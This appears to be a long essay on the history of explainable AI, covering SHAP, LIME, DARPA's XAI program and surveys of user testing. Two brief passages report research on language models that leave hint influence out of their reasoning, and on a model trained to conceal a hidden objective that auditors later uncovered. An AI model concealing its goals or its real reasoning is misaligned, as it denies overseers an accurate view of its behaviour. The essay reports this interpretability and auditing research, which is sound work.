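LIME and saliency maps are still in use, as is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 and is now a standard choice for tabular data. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each one contributes over every order in which they could be added. In the first version of the drone example, the orange patch contributes 0.80 if it is added first and 0.70 if it is added after the shadow, so it gets 0.75. The shadow gets 0.15, for a total equal to the detector's 0.90. These figures are close to LIME's, and the operator still has the same questions about what the drone will do next.

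To explain large language models, researchers have turned to studying the network's internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced parts of a model with more readable components and traced how these led to an answer. The resulting model approximates the original, as LIME's does, but in far more detail. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and interpreting the results takes expertise.

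Users are more likely to see the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. It resembles MYCIN's explanations and is much easier to read, but it may leave out what determined the answer. The model generates it as text, whereas MYCIN's explanations came from a record of the rules it had applied. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time.

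## The DARPA Explainable AI program, 2015 to 2021

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME largely on simulated users, but DARPA wanted explanations that worked for real ones. The program it drew up in 2015 named the end user as its target and paid for experiments with people, yet 11 of its 12 research teams had the job of building machine-learning systems. This makes the program the best single case for studying where the two fields worked together and where they didn't. David Gunning, who managed it, had master's degrees in both computer science and cognitive psychology, so engineers' ignorance of psychology is too simple an explanation for the divide.

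### What DARPA asked for

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) described the intended end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and so needs to understand the reasons for them. He listed six questions this user would have. Two were about why the system made one choice and not another, and the other four were about when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors.

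Gunning's list of six questions included only one of the three that Wiener had reported from airline cockpits, "Why did it do that?" Elsewhere in the briefing, Gunning also wanted explanations to convey how a system would behave in the future. But "What is it doing?" was missing, as it is from the definition of XAI that Sanneman and colleagues quote. A person could answer most of the six questions by studying a system between jobs, whereas someone would ask "What is it doing?" while a job was under way.

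Gunning divided the research into three problems: making models more explainable, designing interfaces that present the explanations, and understanding the psychology of explanation. The first two formed technical area 1, "explainable learners". He expected about 8 to 12 teams there, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Every team was to include a machine-learning group and a human-computer interaction (HCI) group. Technical area 2 covered the psychology. He expected one team, probably from universities, to do mainly theoretical work. It would summarize existing theories of explanation, advise the developers and the evaluator, and then build a computational model of explanation, a program that could predict how good and how effective a given explanation would be.

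DARPA eventually chose 11 developer teams and one psychology team. At the rates in the briefing slides, the developer teams together would have cost between $9 million and $22 million a year. The slides gave no figure for the psychology team.

The ratio of 11 to 1 exaggerates the imbalance, because each developer team was supposed to include its own specialists in users. In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), DARPA told bidders that it would give the model and the interface equal weight, and that both technical areas called for expertise in psychology and cognitive science. A team could even design an interface for an existing system without changing the machine learning.

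But HCI is not the same as human factors. Gunning listed user-experience design, visualization, language generation, cognitive science and mental models under the heading of interfaces. He did not mention human factors or supervisory control, although one of his two test problems involved an operator supervising drones.

Some of DARPA's other answers to bidders narrowed the human side further:

- One bidder asked whether research on how trust develops between people and machines would be relevant. DARPA replied that research on how explanations create trust was in scope, but that the general problem of human-machine trust was not. Most of the human-factors work on trust in automation is about the general problem.
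- Users would be experts in the subject matter but not in machine learning. Developers did not have to adapt explanations to how much a particular user knew.
- Processing times would not count in the evaluation. That is reasonable for early research, but it removed a reason to build explanations that an operator could use during a task.

A team could therefore meet DARPA's requirements without reading Lee and See or testing a display under time pressure, though it was free to do both.

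### Who was on the teams

Work on the program began in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha's 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, five of the developer teams worked on data analytics, in which a system picks out items of interest for an intelligence analyst, three worked on autonomy, in which a system learns to act, and three worked on both. Some teams modified deep networks so that they would learn features people could name. Others trained models that were interpretable to begin with, or treated a finished model as a black box and approximated it, as LIME does. Gunning and Aha write that the program was meant to produce "a suite of new or modified ML techniques" that would help end users when combined with good explanations.

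The psychology team, led by Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was strong. Its members included Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University and Gary Klein, known for studying how experienced people such as fire commanders make decisions on the job. Another member, William Clancey, had found more than three decades earlier that MYCIN's explanations were of little use to students. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey describes the group's task as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers.

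The developer teams also included people who knew about users. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), lists the members of each team. The psychologist John Anderson, who created ACT-R, a well-known computer model of human thinking, was on a team led by the research company PARC. Emilie Roth, first author of the 1987 study in which technicians who passively followed an expert system did worse than those who took an active part, was in the interface group of a team led by the company Charles River Analytics. Her firm, Roth Cognitive Engineering, is the only affiliation listed for the developers that names the discipline.

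DARPA was therefore funding researchers from both traditions through one program. It remained unclear whether the developers could learn what the psychologists knew early enough for it to affect what they built.

### When the psychology was due

The plan had two phases, of 18 and 30 months. The developers and the psychologists started together, so the psychologists were reviewing theories of explanation while the developers were already building systems to explain themselves. Gunning's milestones, counted from the start in May 2017, give this timetable:

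| Date | Developers | Psychology team |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Describe their model, interface and test plan in a proposal | Not yet chosen |
| May 2017 | Start building | Starts reviewing theories |
| November 2017 | Report progress | Interim report due |
| May 2018 | Demonstrate their systems | Final report on theories due |
| Fall 2018 | First evaluation | Working on the computational model |
| May 2019 | Refining their systems | Computational model due |

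The first row matters most because developers won their contracts by proposing particular approaches before the psychologists had anything to give them. Bidders in 2016 had to tell DARPA how they would learn a model, what kind of interface they would design and how they would measure success.

The timetable did less damage than it might have, because the developers kept revising their systems until 2021 and could consult the psychologists throughout. A team that has trained a network to shade the important parts of a picture can improve the colors and captions after reading a report on explanation. But if the team learns from the report that users may need a forecast of what the system will do next, it may have to start again. The psychologists were therefore more likely to influence how developers tested their explanations than which explanations they produced.

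### Explanations after the mission

Under the plan for the autonomy problem, a simulated drone would learn how to carry out missions. The system would explain its behavior "in an after-action review", a structured debriefing that the US Army devised in the 1970s for training exercises. The operator would then decide which tasks to delegate to it in future.

An explanation that comes after the event does not directly improve observability. The operator whose third drone has turned east might learn in the review that it turned back because of a headwind, and that it tends to do so early. She could then give it a shorter route on the next search, but she would have had no help during the first search in deciding whether to override it.

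There were good reasons for waiting. A debriefing gives people time to think and can correct a mental model that they will rely on later. SHERLOCK had already shown how much technicians could learn away from the job. The available methods may also be unable to explain a complicated agent during a task. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recall in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the Charles River team considered its agents so complex that real-time explanations "would not be an option".

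In an earlier project by the same company, part of the explanation could not exist until the task was over. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out to show people when to trust an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent was a neural network trained to estimate how much reward each move would eventually bring. One of the measures on the display was the value estimate error:

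$$\mathrm{VEE} = \sum_{t=N}^{\infty} \bigl|\,Q^*(s_t, a) - V(s_t)\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the present moment and $s_t$ is the state of the game at time $t$. $Q^*(s_t, a)$ is the future reward that the network predicts after action $a$, and $V(s_t)$ is the future reward that the agent actually collects. Both give later rewards less weight. If the network predicts 50 and then 40 over the last two moves of a game, but the agent collects 20 and then 15, the error is 30 + 25 = 55. A large error suggests that the agent has misjudged its situation. The software can calculate the error only after playing the game to the end, which the researchers acknowledge cannot be done in real time.

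Their other measure does not depend on the future. It is the distance from the present state to the most similar one that the agent met in training:

$$\mathrm{DNTS}(s_N) = \min_{s^* \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert \mathcal{F}(s^*) - \mathcal{F}(s_N) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of stored training states, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the network's internal summary of a state, taken from its second-to-last layer. A long distance means the agent is in a state unlike those it saw in training. In principle, a display could show an operator this warning in time to act on it.

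### How the program measured explanations

Gunning and Aha write that explainability has to be tested by how explanations help people, although it would be convenient to measure it automatically. Hoffman's team supplied a model of how explanations should help. In this model, a user receives an explanation and finds it more or less satisfying. The explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, and a better mental model improves performance on the task. The experience leads the user to trust the system when it deserves trust and to use it accordingly.

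Each step had its own kind of measurement:

- *Satisfaction* is the user's rating of how clear, complete and useful an explanation is.
- *Mental model* covers how well the user understands the system, including whether the user can predict what it will do in a new situation.
- *Task performance* is how well the user does the job that the system is meant to support.
- *Trust* is whether the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to.

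Researchers could also check an explanation against a list of desirable features before anyone used it. The psychology team later developed detailed measures and a scorecard of its own.

Separating the steps was an advance on asking people whether they liked an explanation, but two standard human-factors measures, workload and situation awareness, had no category of their own. Situation awareness concerns what is happening now, whereas the program's mental-model measures concerned how the system generally behaves.

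The plan called for four experimental conditions. In three of them, people would do a task using the new system with all, some or none of its explanations. In the fourth, the control, they would use an up-to-date system that had not been designed to produce explanations.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because both use the same model. The partial version helps show which features of an explanation matter. The control shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its accuracy, in which case people might do better with the ordinary system and no explanation. The design is sound, but it addresses a machine-learning researcher's question, whether explanations add anything to a model. A human-factors researcher might have added a group with more training, or one with a simpler display of what the system was doing. None of the four conditions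 had people do the task without AI.

The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator and, with help from Hoffman's team, prepared a template for the first round. But the developers chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments. Gunning had planned for the laboratory to test all the systems on common problems in the second phase, and he had asked bidders to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project".

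### Charles River's two experiments

Gunning and Aha report that the Charles River team based its interface on principles of cognitive systems engineering. The team's work is therefore a good test of what contact between explainable AI and human-factors science could achieve.

The Amidar agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations. It seemed to hide from enemies and dodge down side streets at the last moment, so anyone watching could easily credit it with clever tactics. But it played worse when the researchers removed an enemy, which should have made the game easier. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues compare it to an actor who can explain leaving the room only by pointing to the script, and has no idea what he would have done in a different play. They spent a long time looking for errors in their explanation software before they suspected the agent.

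Druce, Harradon and Tittle tested their Amidar display on 18 people, who watched the agents either with or without explanations. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.32 with explanations and 2.60 without. Acceptance of the system was 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without. In the abstract, they describe both differences as statistically significant, but in the results section they report a p-value of 0.058 for trust, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and call that difference not significant. People who had seen the explanations were only slightly better at predicting how well an agent would perform.

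Even a clear rise in trust would have been hard to interpret. These agents failed when someone made small changes to the game, so an explanation that conveyed this properly might have made people trust them less, at least in some situations. The trust questionnaire included a statement about whether participants could judge when to trust the agent, but the trust score averaged responses to it with responses to others, such as whether they were confident in the agent. Because all the statements were positive, a display that made people uncritically enthusiastic would have scored well.

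The team's final experiment was much closer to what human-factors researchers would want. Participants with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II fought small battles and could choose whether to hand some of their troops to an AI helper. A first version had failed because people without a background in AI could not absorb the explanation it needed in the hour available. The researchers then simplified the game and deliberately gave the AI some faults. In about a third of the rounds, it would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. One fault appeared whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

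Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying explanations of recorded games. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues found that the explanations improved both mental models and performance, with no evidence of significant improvement without them. Participants got better at switching the AI on when it would do well and off when it would not, which is a direct measure of calibrated trust. Some also moved their own troops to lure enemies out of the corner where the AI would fail.

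The explanations had to correct what the researchers call "impressively wrong" ideas about the AI. Participants said the AI was scared of big enemies, or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was attacking whatever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. The researchers had to guide people through the interface, ask them to read explanations aloud, and show them stark examples of good and bad play.

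The explanations and the teaching therefore produced the result together. The result also depended on faults that could be described in one sentence because the researchers had planted them. The Amidar agent's natural failures followed no such simple rule. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict. The experience of airline pilots who had struggled with five ways to change altitude may support this view.

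### Oregon State's after-action reviews

A team at Oregon State University reached a similar view of teaching through a series of experiments on agents that play strategy games. The participants knew such games but had no training in AI. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarize the experiments in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*.

The first study had 124 participants, who watched an agent make 14 decisions about which part of a map to attack. One group had no explanations, a second saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars breaking down the rewards it expected from each action, and a fourth saw both. Participants then described how the agent worked, and only the group with both kinds of explanation did this significantly better than the group with none. Every group predicted the agent's next move well on some decisions and badly on others,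 and there was no sign that anyone improved with practice.

The researchers wondered whether people had trouble forming a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of its world. They built a new agent that looked ahead, predicting what would follow from each possible move, and they could display its reasoning as a tree of moves and outcomes. In a study with 22 students, the 11 who saw the full tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw an agent without look-ahead.

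The researchers noticed that these students had to understand the agent and also invent a method for doing so. This led to After-Action Review for AI, which adapts the Army's procedure. A facilitator first describes the domain and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the agent states what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

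Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. All watched the same agent lose the same game and saw the same tree of its reasoning. Their task was to find the flaws in that reasoning. The researchers had selected ten of the agent's own mistakes and exaggerated some to make them noticeable. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two soldiers of a certain type when it could produce only one. The 33 people in the review group answered a set of questions about each decision and each problem, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 explored the tree as they liked.

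The review group reported an average of 13.2 problems each, against 6.3 in the other group. Average recall, the share of the ten flaws that a participant found, was 0.233 with the review and 0.080 without it. Precision, the share of reported problems that were real flaws, was 0.179 with the review and 0.116 without it. All three differences were statistically significant. The odds of a participant finding a given flaw were about six times as high with the review.

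These are large gains from a low base. Even with the review, participants missed roughly three-quarters of the flaws, and more than four out of five problems they reported were not flaws. They could spend up to 40 minutes on each of two decisions, which suits someone deciding whether to adopt a system but not someone supervising one. Because both groups had the explanation, the experiment measures the value of the review procedure but not how much the explanation contributed. The review combined questions, labels and a fixed order of work, so it is unclear which part helped most.

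The experiment does show that giving people a full and accurate account of an agent's reasoning was not enough. Participants who had the tree but no procedure found 8 percent of the flaws. Dodge and colleagues concluded that XAI researchers should treat explanation as a kind of education rather than an object to deliver. In the same year, Clancey and Hoffman published a paper on what XAI could learn from intelligent tutoring systems.

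Khanna and colleagues also measured participants' workload with the NASA Task Load Index. This and the Army's procedure clearly show that the team borrowed from outside machine learning. But they borrowed mainly from training and education, which suited a task done after the event. The task did not require the displays that human-factors researchers had designed for people in the middle of an operation.

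### What the program had to show in 2021

By the end, the developers had run a great many experiments. Matt Turek, who had taken over as program manager, gave a total of 12,700 participants in a 2021 presentation. Of these, 10,800 took part unsupervised, working through an experiment on their own on a service such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, drew several conclusions from the studies:

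- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave them.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help.
- They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

For a field in which studies with people had been rare, 12,700 participants is a remarkable number. It is weaker evidence about operators than it might seem, because about 85 percent of the participants worked unsupervised and many online workers have no experience of the job in question. Supervised participants were not necessarily experts either. Those at Oregon State were gamers standing in for military or medical users. Some studies did use experts, including one by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare in which radiologists saw examples chosen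 to explain how an algorithm had judged X-rays for a collapsed lung.

Turek's conclusion about mental effort would not have surprised a human-factors researcher, but workload had not been one of the program's main measures. Some of the other successes he presented had little to do with end users. For example, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was using the right parts of an image, which raised its accuracy on pictures of birds from 82.3 to 85.0 percent. This helps developers even if users never see an explanation.

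In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues describe two parts of the original plan that were dropped. One was the set of common test problems, which were already missing from the revised schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019. By then the developers were working on Atari games, simulated cars, the electrical grid, questions about movies, and videos of people cooking, and it is hard to imagine one task that would have suited them all. Without common problems, however, nobody could tell which team's explanations worked best, because a good result might come from the explanation, an easy task or a well-designed experiment.

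The program also did not produce a computational model of explanation, which the retrospective calls "a bridge too far". Such a model would have predicted the quality of an explanation, giving developers something they could optimize without running an experiment each time. It would have put psychology into a form that machine-learning researchers are used to. The psychologists instead delivered literature reviews, advice and methods of measurement, which developers had to read before deciding for themselves what to change.

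Human factors had more influence on the evaluation. A cognitive systems engineer led its final stage, and the evaluators developed an explanation scoring system that rated the design of each team's user study, including the task, the choice of users and the analysis. The system could be used to identify a badly designed experiment before its results misled anyone, but not to work out what an operator needed to see. In the retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues called for future XAI research to draw more on human factors.

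## The charge that researchers built explanations for themselves

In May 2017, the month DARPA's teams started work, the website of an upcoming workshop on explainable AI listed 23 related papers that researchers had suggested. Two computer scientists and a psychologist at the University of Melbourne used the list to test their suspicion that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and not for the intended users. Their paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), argued that this was the case. The subtitle borrows from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on letting programmers design it.

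### The argument and its remedy

The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers rely on their own intuition to decide what makes a good explanation.
2. They understand the models much better than the intended users do, so an explanation that satisfies them may be no use to anyone else.
3. They seldom test explanations on the intended users, so they do not find out.
4. Their explanations are therefore likely to fail those users.

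The first three steps describe how researchers work, and other researchers can check them by reading papers. The fourth is a prediction that does not strictly follow from the others, since an untested explanation may still be a good one. Only experiments on what people do with explanations can show whether the prediction is correct.

As a remedy, Miller and colleagues proposed building on what psychologists and philosophers know about how people explain things to each other. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reviewed more than 250 publications on the subject. One of his main findings was that people's questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, and often doesn't state the alternative.

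The operator who asks why drone 3 turned east may mean "instead of continuing the search", in which case a low battery is a good answer. But she may mean "instead of returning to the western landing site". A low battery does not answer that question, because it is a reason to fly to either site. She needs to know that the western site is upwind. A list of the most influential inputs, such as LIME produces, does not distinguish between the two questions.

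Miller and colleagues also reported that people prefer simple explanations, even over more probable ones. They suggested that simpler explanations might therefore be more useful when the main goal is to establish trust. A human-factors researcher would have reason to worry about this advice, since a simple explanation could lead people to trust a system more than they should.

### What was on the reading list

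Miller and colleagues set aside one of the 23 papers because it was a review of psychological research on explanation. They scored the other 22 and judged 17 to be on topic. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the remaining 14, four had an evaluation based on studies of human behavior, including the LIME paper, with its experiments on online workers and graduate students.

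They also checked whether each paper drew on social science. A paper scored 1 if it cited at least one article, backed by experiments, on how people explain things, and 2 if it also derived a method of generating explanations from such research. According to the text, four on-topic papers cited relevant social science, and one of those four built on it. The results table instead has four papers that scored 1 and a fifth that scored 2, which matches the paper-by-paper results in the appendix. Both counts are fewer than a third of the 17.

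The appendix also shows that no on-topic paper both cited the social science and reported testing its explanations on people. Four reported tests and five cited the social science, though two of those five had nothing to test. With so few papers, the lack of overlap could easily be chance.

Miller and colleagues described the survey as light and merely illustrative. It is limited because the list depended on what people happened to send in and went back as far as 1991. It is also only indirect evidence about human factors. Miller and colleagues said in their introduction that they were looking for influence from human factors as well as from psychology and philosophy, but their scoring rule required the cited article to be about human explanation or how people attribute causes. An XAI paper built around Sarter and Woods's studies of autopilots, or Lee and See's work on trust, would have scored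 zero.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

The best-known figure on how often explanations are tested with people comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025). They worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. Three readers scored each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, contained a human study of some kind.

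This is a low estimate, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers and in effect counted them all as having no human study. The group of 253 included only papers whose title or abstract had a phrase combining a word like "human" or "user" with a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research, or "participants". The search would have missed *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract describes an empirical study with 149 participants but has none of the required phrases.

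Suh and colleagues argue that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7 percent, but the error may be larger than that. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues read the main text of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found user studies in 22 percent, about 30 times the share that Suh and colleagues report. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since many of Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers probably just applied an existing method or mentioned XAI in passing. Nauta and colleagues' figure is a much better measure of how often people who invent explanation methods test them with users.

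Suh and colleagues also misreport the earlier survey. They write that Miller and colleagues looked at 23 papers published at the 2017 workshop and found that none had empirical testing. The papers actually came from the workshop's reading list. Miller and colleagues scored 22 of them, and five had tested with people, including all four on-topic papers and one they judged off topic.

A third group counted user studies of counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for the system to reach another decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned $1,000 more. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found 100 distinct methods of generating these. Researchers had tested 25 of the methods on people, and in only seven cases did they compare one method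 with another. (The abstract gives the share as 21 percent, which appears to be 25 out of all 117 papers surveyed.)

| Survey | What it covered | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers from a workshop reading list | 4 papers, or 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Keane and colleagues | 100 methods for counterfactual explanations | 25% |
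| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract | At least 0.7% |

The three surveys based on reading all the papers agree fairly well. Between a fifth and a third of the researchers who introduced a method also tested it on people, which supports "seldom" but not "almost never". In Nauta and colleagues' data, the share stayed at around 20 percent from year to year, even as more papers included other kinds of measurements.

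But the charge was about tests on the *intended* users, and those were rarer. In Nauta and colleagues' survey, only 23 percent of the papers with a user study had used experts in the relevant subject, which is about 16 of all 312 papers, or 5 percent. Not all the other studies had the wrong participants, since some methods are meant for the general public. Suh and colleagues read the 128 papers with human studies and found that many had recruited college students to stand in for doctors or pilots. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, yes or no.

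### When intuition replaces evidence

A third of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' survey supported their method only with examples that the researchers had chosen and found convincing. This is good evidence that researchers rely on intuition. The other two-thirds may rely on it too, because a numerical measure can be an intuition written as an equation.

Counterfactual explanations show how this happens. A standard way to generate one is to search for the smallest change that would alter the decision:

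$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \bigl[\,\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')\,\bigr], \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{s_k}$$

Here $x$ is the actual case, $x'$ is an altered version of it, $f$ is the model, and $y'$ is the output that would have meant a different decision. The distance $d$ adds up the changes to each input $k$, each divided by $s_k$, the amount that input typically varies. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strictly the altered case has to produce the new output.

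Suppose drone 3 would have kept searching if its battery had been 9 points higher or if the headwind had been 4 knots lower. If battery levels typically vary by 10 points and headwinds by 5 knots, the distances are 0.9 and 0.8. The formula gives the headwind as the explanation because 0.8 is smaller. The operator can't change the wind, but she could send the next drone out with a fuller battery.

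The formula assumes that people find the nearest alternative the most plausible. Keane and colleagues found no user study showing which measure of distance, if any, matches what people consider close. A method might explain the price of a two-room house by describing a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very near but makes no sense. In a real example, they compared two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. The generated one was about ten times closer to the original than the one taken from actual data (3.88 against 38.29), but it had a spike that did not fit the rest of the data. They doubted that users would find either counterfactual plausible.

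Researchers also generally agree that a counterfactual should change few features, but what they count as "few" ranges from one or two features in some papers to between 8 and 30 in others. Researchers have rarely checked their intuitions about simplicity against users, but a group at the University of Ulm asked people to rate explanations and found that they preferred two or three changes to one.

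### Whether researchers are unlike their users

Miller and colleagues offered no evidence of their own that people who understand models judge explanations differently from everyone else. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Who in XAI* by comparing people with and without a background in AI. Participants saw one agent that justified its actions in plain language, one that described its actions without justifying them, and one that displayed only numbers, which were estimates of future reward like the Amidar agent's.

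Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, but for different reasons. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, people with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully make sense of them. People without that background saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

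This complicates the charge. If researchers and users reacted in opposite ways, a researcher might notice a problem when a colleague from another department tried the system. Here, if a researcher had shown the numbers to colleagues and to strangers, both would have approved.

Nimmo and colleagues found smaller differences between people than one might expect from the charge. Their participants checked a program that flagged toxic comments, using LIME explanations that showed which words had influenced its decisions. Previous experience with AI had no detectable relationship to participants' understanding of the explanations, engagement, or trust in the system. Age and the personality trait of openness were related to understanding, but the researchers concluded that tailoring explanations to fine-grained personal traits was probably a distraction. However, they had recruited members of the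 public for a task that needs no special knowledge. Participants with some experience of AI may have been much more like the other participants than like people who design explanation methods for a living.

Experience with the job may matter more than personality or knowledge of AI. Neither study tested this difference, which human-factors researchers have usually cared about most.

### Forty years of neglected research

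Some of the strongest criticism came from inside DARPA's program. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, wrote that XAI developers often assert what makes a good explanation and then build software that implements it, without showing that the idea was right or that the software helps anyone. In their view, this work had often ignored more than 40 years of human-centered research.

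Mueller and colleagues, several of whom were from human factors, used the figure of 40 years for research on explanation in expert systems and tutoring programs, not for human-factors research. If they are right, XAI researchers neglected their own predecessors as well as another discipline. Unlike Miller and colleagues, Mueller's group did not count anything, so it is hard to say how widespread the neglect was. It was not total, since someone in the field had put a 1991 paper by Swartout and two colleagues on the workshop's reading list.

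The critics also disagreed about which older research mattered most. Miller thought researchers could learn a lot about design and implementation from expert systems but should build on newer theories from social science, since much of the social science on explanation came after those systems. Mueller and colleagues put more weight on what earlier developers had learned by building systems and watching people use them.

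They also described a scorecard that ranks systems by how well they help users work out explanations for themselves. A system with no explanation ranks lowest. Highlighted features, such as heat maps, rank just above that, because they thought these did not help much alone. Examples of the system's failures rank much higher, and an account of why it failed ranks highest. The ranking is a judgment about what supports reasoning, not a measured result. Still, Nauta and colleagues found that the field's most common type of explanation was a score for the importance of each feature, which is similar to the highlighted features near the bottom of the scorecard.

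William Clancey, who co-wrote the paper, had already gone further. Clancey (2019) argued on a panel at a human-factors meeting in Seattle that the problem was to design automation that fits how people think and work, and that explanation was only a small part of it. An explanation has to suit the job, the setting and the roles of other people. Someone who has to decide within seconds needs a quite different explanation from a planner who can spend days with a program. He said DARPA's researchers had not yet considered this.

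Clancey's example was the Boeing 737 Max 8, which had crashed twice in the previous year after automatic software repeatedly pushed the nose down. He argued that adding an explanation module would not have prevented the crashes, and that the real faults lay in how the manufacturer and the regulator designed and certified such systems and trained people to use them. This was his opinion, and a display showing what the software was doing and which sensor it was relying on might have helped the pilots. But someone would have had to decide early on that pilots needed such a display, so the example still supports his main point that an explanation added to a finished system comes too late.

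Clancey also criticized his audience of human-factors researchers. He said they had generally concentrated on failures during operations, while the most important failures were now happening in research and development. He wanted them to simulate whole workplaces, including what people do all day, before anyone built the automation. By this account, XAI researchers had neglected users, and human-factors researchers had paid too little attention to the stage at which developers decide what to build.

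### The case for testing without people

Defenders of the field can point to the exception that Doshi-Velez and Kim made for immature methods. Miller and colleagues also accepted proxy measures for early work, and did not want every paper to include an experiment on human behavior. A small change in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far too many to show participants. Nauta and colleagues also cite human-computer interaction researchers who argue that testing a rough design on users too soon can lead people to abandon a good idea.

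Users also cannot answer some questions about an explanation, such as whether it describes the model accurately. If a model has learned nonsense from bad data, an accurate explanation of it will look like nonsense, and people may rate it poorly. Testing on users alone would favor methods whose explanations match what people expect. Other tests need no participants. Researchers exposed faulty saliency maps, for example, by randomizing a network's weights. Evaluators have to establish whether an explanation is true of the model before they test whether it helps anyone.

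But the argument for waiting assumes that tests on people come later. The steady 20 percent in Nauta and colleagues' survey doesn't show whether they do, because it covers only papers that introduce methods, and other researchers may test a method after it becomes popular. Nauta and colleagues also found 49 papers that only applied or evaluated existing methods, most of them from 2019 and 2020, but these did not necessarily involve people. Many of the proxies still lack the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for.

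### Developers as users

A more fundamental objection is that researchers and developers need explanations too. Clancey recalled in Seattle that MYCIN's builders used its explanation system every day to refine their models of disease and diagnosis. People who have to find a system's errors are not at fault for building explanations for themselves.

This use has become more important with large language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included examining the network's internal features and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed. Anthropic's researchers later used similar methods to examine some models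 before release, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

In such an audit, the people using the tools are their intended users, and the exercise had a known right answer. By the standards of Doshi-Velez and Kim, it was a good test on real users. However, it does not isolate the value of looking inside the network, because the successful teams also had the training data. It also does not defend a method whose inventors present it as a help to doctors or drone operators. The charge therefore depends on what each researcher promised. DARPA had promised explanations for end users, and Ribeiro and colleagues had offered LIME to both experts and non-experts.

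Most developers, however, are data scientists rather than interpretability researchers, and they download tools that someone else wrote. If XAI researchers had been building for people like themselves, these users should have been the easiest to satisfy.

### What data scientists made of the tools

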